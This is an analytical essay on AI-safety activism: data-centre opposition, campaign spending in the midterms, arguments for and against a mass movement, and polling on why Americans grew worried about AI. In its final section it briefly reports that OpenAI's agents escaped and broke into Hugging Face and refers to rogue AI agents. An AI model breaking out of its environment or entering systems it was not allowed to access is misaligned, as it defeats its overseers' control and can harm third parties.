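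Earlier results were more mixed. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) observe that local campaigns do best against speculative, early-stage proposals, which were unlikely to go ahead anyway. A count of cancelled projects therefore overstates what the campaigns achieved. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build.

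In the midterm elections, rival campaign groups tried to elect candidates who shared their views on AI. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed candidates who want stricter rules and had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring. Public First, a network linked to Anthropic, supported candidates who favour safety measures. The two groups clashed in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Public First backed Alex Bores. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that even $19 million was not enough to elect Bores, and that Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won.

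Leicht thinks the fight also did harm because congressional leaders began encouraging members not to take any position on AI. Politicians have good reason to keep quiet if they expect any statement about AI to draw millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If so, the groups' records mostly show how well they picked winners.

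The least demanding of these campaigns has changed the most rules, but that doesn't show that small demands are a better use of effort. A town can refuse a data centre by itself, while an international ban requires governments to agree. Blocking a hundred data centres might still do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argues that campaigners who build a popular movement for AI safety will lose control of it. Few people join a movement because of complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or technology companies. These recruits commit to particular demands, but the useful demands keep changing because nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of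 GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today, and its members might see changing it as a betrayal.

Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die. The leaders of an AI movement can't show members that a new demand is an improvement, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. He expects the movement to drift towards simpler causes with clearer goals, such as hostility to large companies.

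Leicht's evidence is mostly analogy. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind one demand, but he notes that the UK Independence Party did badly in the years after the campaign won. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British abolitionists. They formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade 20 years later. Abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades. The abolitionists moved from a limited demand to a larger one more easily than Leicht's theory would predict. But the whole process took about 50 years, and few people who fear superintelligence think they have that long.

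Campaigners can also word a demand so that it doesn't go out of date. The 2025 superintelligence statement gives conditions for ending its proposed ban without setting a limit on computing power or naming any model. But a government couldn't enforce the ban until somebody defined what it covers, which would restart the argument over thresholds.

Leicht also worries that campaigning could discredit the support AI safety already has. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. He thinks they did so because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If safety organisations had recruited the opponents, the industry could have dismissed them as astroturf, meaning a paid campaign that imitates a grassroots movement. Sacks already talks about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The accusation is harder to sustain now that dozens of towns have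 voted against data centres, but it could still hurt a group that depends on a few large donations.

Leicht does not object to narrowly focused campaigns. He recommends organisations that credibly speak for one group or issue, such as Encode, which combined its youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. A small organisation can change its demands without consulting thousands of members, so his argument applies more to PauseAI than to ControlAI's meetings with parliamentarians.

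### One party's cause

De Simone fears that AI could become a partisan issue in the United States, as climate change did. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI. The parties were level by 2025, and Democrats have since become more concerned than Republicans.

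The table adds later figures from Labow, Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2025 | 51% | 50% | Tech Brew |
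| | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | Roser |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Late 2024 | 56% | 45% | Rutgers |
| | Summer 2026 | 44% | 56% | Rutgers |
| AI needs strict regulation | Summer 2026 | 62% | 57% | Rutgers |

Democrats and Republicans now feel differently about AI but want similar rules. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Labow's poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

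A campaign about human control may therefore divide the parties less than one about the environmental effects of data centres. The British ranking of willingness to act, in which the environment came first, may be a poor guide for American campaigners. But opposition to data centres does not yet follow party lines, as Schneier and Sanders point out, perhaps because people of both parties pay electricity bills.

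The campaigns probably didn't cause the reversal. In the Rutgers surveys, it happened between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, when Trump returned to office and resisted limits on the industry, and people often adopt the views of their party's leader. Opinions of the companies changed in the same direction. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Democrats also became less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), as one would expect when they don't trust the president in charge of it.

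Campaign money could still widen the gap. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to opposing camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it. Ordinary voters have not clearly split the same way. In Labow's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. That could change quickly if a Democratic Congress passes AI bills and Trump vetoes them. Kahan and colleagues' work on cultural cognition suggests that people may become more willing to doubt a danger when they see their own side oppose a measure to address it.

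### Data centres and corporate power

Schneier and Sanders support people who oppose data centres, but fear that these fights hide a larger problem, the power of a few very rich companies. American firms are spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centres in 2026. The market for business software is about twice that size, and AI companies hope to capture it along with several other industries. These companies can withstand losing a fair number of local fights, and may even prefer them to an argument about how schools, hospitals and law firms should use their products. The building boom could also end without any campaign if people switch to smaller models that run on their own devices.

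The essay gives no evidence that people who fight a data centre pay less attention to everything else. The nearest experiments suggest otherwise. Brodeur and colleagues found that a text about AI's energy use made people more negative about AI in general, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not generally reduce concern about present harms. A planning meeting may also be the only place where officials have to listen to what residents think of AI.

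Time and money limit campaigns more than attention does. Residents who have spent two years and a large legal budget fighting one building may have little left for the measures Schneier and Sanders favor, such as a tax on AI computation or publicly controlled AI. A campaign against one building also ends when the council decides, unless somebody gives the campaigners a reason to stay together.

Schneier and Sanders don't want campaigns to focus on superintelligence either. They think AI companies profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful, and they call the concentration of wealth and power the greatest existential risk society faces. Someone who fears human extinction could agree that a campaign can have too small a target, but reply that a campaign about wealth hides the larger danger.

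### Radical and moderate groups

Leicht expects that a movement would discredit moderate organisations, because few people know enough about AI safety to tell one group from another. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed the attack on the rhetoric of "doomers". According to Transformer, the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence.

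Moderate organisations sometimes protect themselves by cutting ties with people who make extreme statements. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when podcast clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words.

Some research suggests that radicals can help moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied whether a second group in the same movement had radical tactics or aims. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such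 as destroying property. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, so people identified with them more.

Radical aims did not have this effect. This matters for AI because PauseAI and MIRI combine a radical demand with lawful tactics. Some campaigners hope that a call for a worldwide halt will make a modest law on safety testing look reasonable by comparison, but these experiments provide little evidence for this.

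Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees them as clearly distinct. Participants in the experiments could easily tell them apart because they had read about two separate groups a few minutes before answering. Newspaper readers may learn only that "AI safety activists" did something, and the groups often share donors, which makes it easier for opponents to link them. The experiments also measured how people responded to a description, whereas after a real attack, news coverage continues for weeks, and politicians and companies tell people whom to blame.

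Social Change Lab cites a real case, Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Most people disliked its methods, and the group said its direct action had failed. But the lab credits the protests with drawing much more attention to home insulation, and says more moderate groups then helped change policy. Energy prices were also rising sharply at about that time, which would have made people more interested in insulation anyway. Cathy Rogers of the lab warns that violence can tarnish a whole movement.

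For AI, the effect probably depends on what people already know. Someone who knows a moderate group and its proposals may like the group better after reading about hunger strikers, but someone who first hears of AI safety through a petrol bomb attack has no moderate group to compare the attackers with.

### The case for a broad alliance

Extinction came last in both the American and British rankings of messages, so a campaign that talks about nothing else starts with a small audience. A broad alliance brings in people who were never moved by warnings of extinction. McCoy, of Humans First, adds that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that whoever has organised voters behind them will decide what those laws contain. He expects lawmakers to leave out existential risk if the people who worry about it stay out of ordinary politics.

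Such alliances already exist. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". They had all endorsed a declaration of priorities for AI policy, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank. One priority is "Keeping Humans In Charge". A union could read this as a promise that machines won't replace its members, and an AI safety researcher as a promise to prevent loss of control. The alliance may hold together partly because its supporters don't have to agree on which it means.

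A draft law from mid-2026 made AI safety groups choose between national safety rules and keeping many state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, proposed by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would have applied a version of the most ambitious state safety laws to the whole country. In exchange, it would have overridden many other state laws on AI development, which the industry had long wanted. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, even ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings and did not mention the bill's safety rules.

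This is the best evidence for the fear that a broad alliance will drop extinction risk from legislation. Leicht explains that the alliance had formed to defeat the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws, and that most of its members, such as child safety groups and unions, would never accept a deal that gave up those laws in exchange for narrow safety rules. People with different aims can agree to stop a bill much more easily than they can agree on what a new one should contain, because then somebody has to give something up.

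A more favourable explanation is that safety groups were betting that Congress would offer a better deal later. Leicht, who liked the draft, concedes that it was almost certainly never going to pass. The bet has looked better since the midterms. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If the next bill covers child protection and chatbots but not the most advanced systems, Leicht will have been right about the alliance.

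Other critics doubt that the partners can work together day to day. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that passionate newcomers with a poor grasp of the subject would overwhelm the specialists, and mentions disputes over how much water data centres use. Rogers replies that technical people underestimate the public. She credits the climate movement's success to one overall goal, slowing and reversing warming, which very different groups could pursue in their own ways. AI campaigners have no such goal and little in common except an opponent. They include striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers studying superintelligence.

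A single demand with many reasons behind it might solve this, as PauseAI hopes. The demand would need to be both popular and useful against the most serious risks. Stopping development is a poor candidate, since only 30% of Americans chose it in the Quinnipiac poll. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. A parent, a union member and a person who fears extinction could all support such a law for their own reasons, though they might still disagree about what the standards should test.

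### What raised public worry?

Campaigners and their opponents both often attribute the public's unease about AI to campaigning. By the autumn of 2026, that unease was widespread. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News found that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Roser compared five surveys with differently worded questions, conducted between March and October, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one.

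Roser used only surveys that had recruited people at random. Many online polls take anyone who signs up, which can distort the results. In one that Roser cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a Pew survey that used a random sample. The Rutgers surveys did not use random samples, so their figures may be less reliable.

The 73% also doesn't show that most Americans think extinction is likely. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Roser's conclusion that most Americans believe such a risk exists is fair.

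Knowing when worry about AI rose can help explain why. Pew Research Center has asked Americans nearly the same question since 2021, and The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reproduces the results.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

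Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. During that period ChatGPT became popular, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, and company leaders signed the statement on extinction. People were therefore encountering AI in daily life, hearing from campaigners and hearing warnings from companies at the same time. ControlAI's paid videos and the escape of OpenAI's agents came much later, so neither can explain the rise.

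More recent changes are harder to see in the overall figure. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. That could matter for mobilisation, since anger went together with willingness to act in the Social Change Lab experiment. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in June, the first time this group had been a majority. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, particularly among young adults. Both surveys took place before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

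*Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a sharp rise, also driven by young adults, in the share of Americans who expect AI to harm the environment and schools. ControlAI and MIRI don't campaign on either subject. Opponents of data centres could claim some of the credit for the concern about the environment, but the concern about schools seems more likely to come from the experience of people who were recently students or who have children in school.

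Paid videos can't have moved national opinion much by themselves. Even if each of the 3.4 million views of ControlAI's two big collaborations came from a different American adult, the videos would have reached only 1.3% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. If they had made 5% of those viewers newly worried, the share of adults who are worried would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Campaigns could have a larger effect indirectly, through the journalists and politicians who repeat their arguments, but no poll measures that.

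The summer's incidents are a more obvious candidate. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". But when it asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm, compared with 55% in March. Polls on the pace of development show no clear jump either. In a Fox News poll from early in the year, described in Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026), six in ten voters said AI was moving too quickly. The figure was 71% in a May poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64% in Labow's September poll. The questions and samples differed, so a real change of several points in either direction could have gone undetected.

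Questions about daily life and speed may also be the wrong ones for detecting a change in fear. A person could become much more afraid of disobedient AI agents without expecting them to make daily life worse. When Quinnipiac asked what concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Without an answer to the same question from before July, nobody can tell whether 33% is high or low.

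AI companies issued frequent warnings in the same period, from Anthropic's post in June to Amodei's call for a slower pace in September. People might find such warnings alarming because they come from those who know the technology best. But 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the warnings may instead have made people dislike the companies more. A poll that measures only how concerned people are would count both reactions as concern.

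The evidence on whether using AI makes people worry about it is contradictory. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a Gallup finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about AI. Use may cause some of that fear, but wealthy countries also differ from poor ones in many other ways. The share of Americans who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in less than two years. Daily users in the United States are about as worried as everyone else (48%, compared with 50% of all adults in the Rutgers survey). If use alone caused worry, they should be clearly more worried, unless worried people also avoid AI, which would hide the effect. People can also experience AI without using it, for instance when an employer's software rejects their job application.

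The available data can't separate these causes, because all four operated in the same months and most Americans encountered several of them. Pollsters seldom ask the same question often enough to show whether opinion moved in the week of an incident or two weeks later, after companies and campaigners had responded. There is no group of Americans who heard about the break-in but not about Anthropic's warnings. The causes also influence each other. An incident gives a company a reason to issue a warning and a campaigner a story to tell, and a campaign may lead a newspaper to treat the incident as important.

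Asking people directly wouldn't help much. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the 1984 film *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control what happens.
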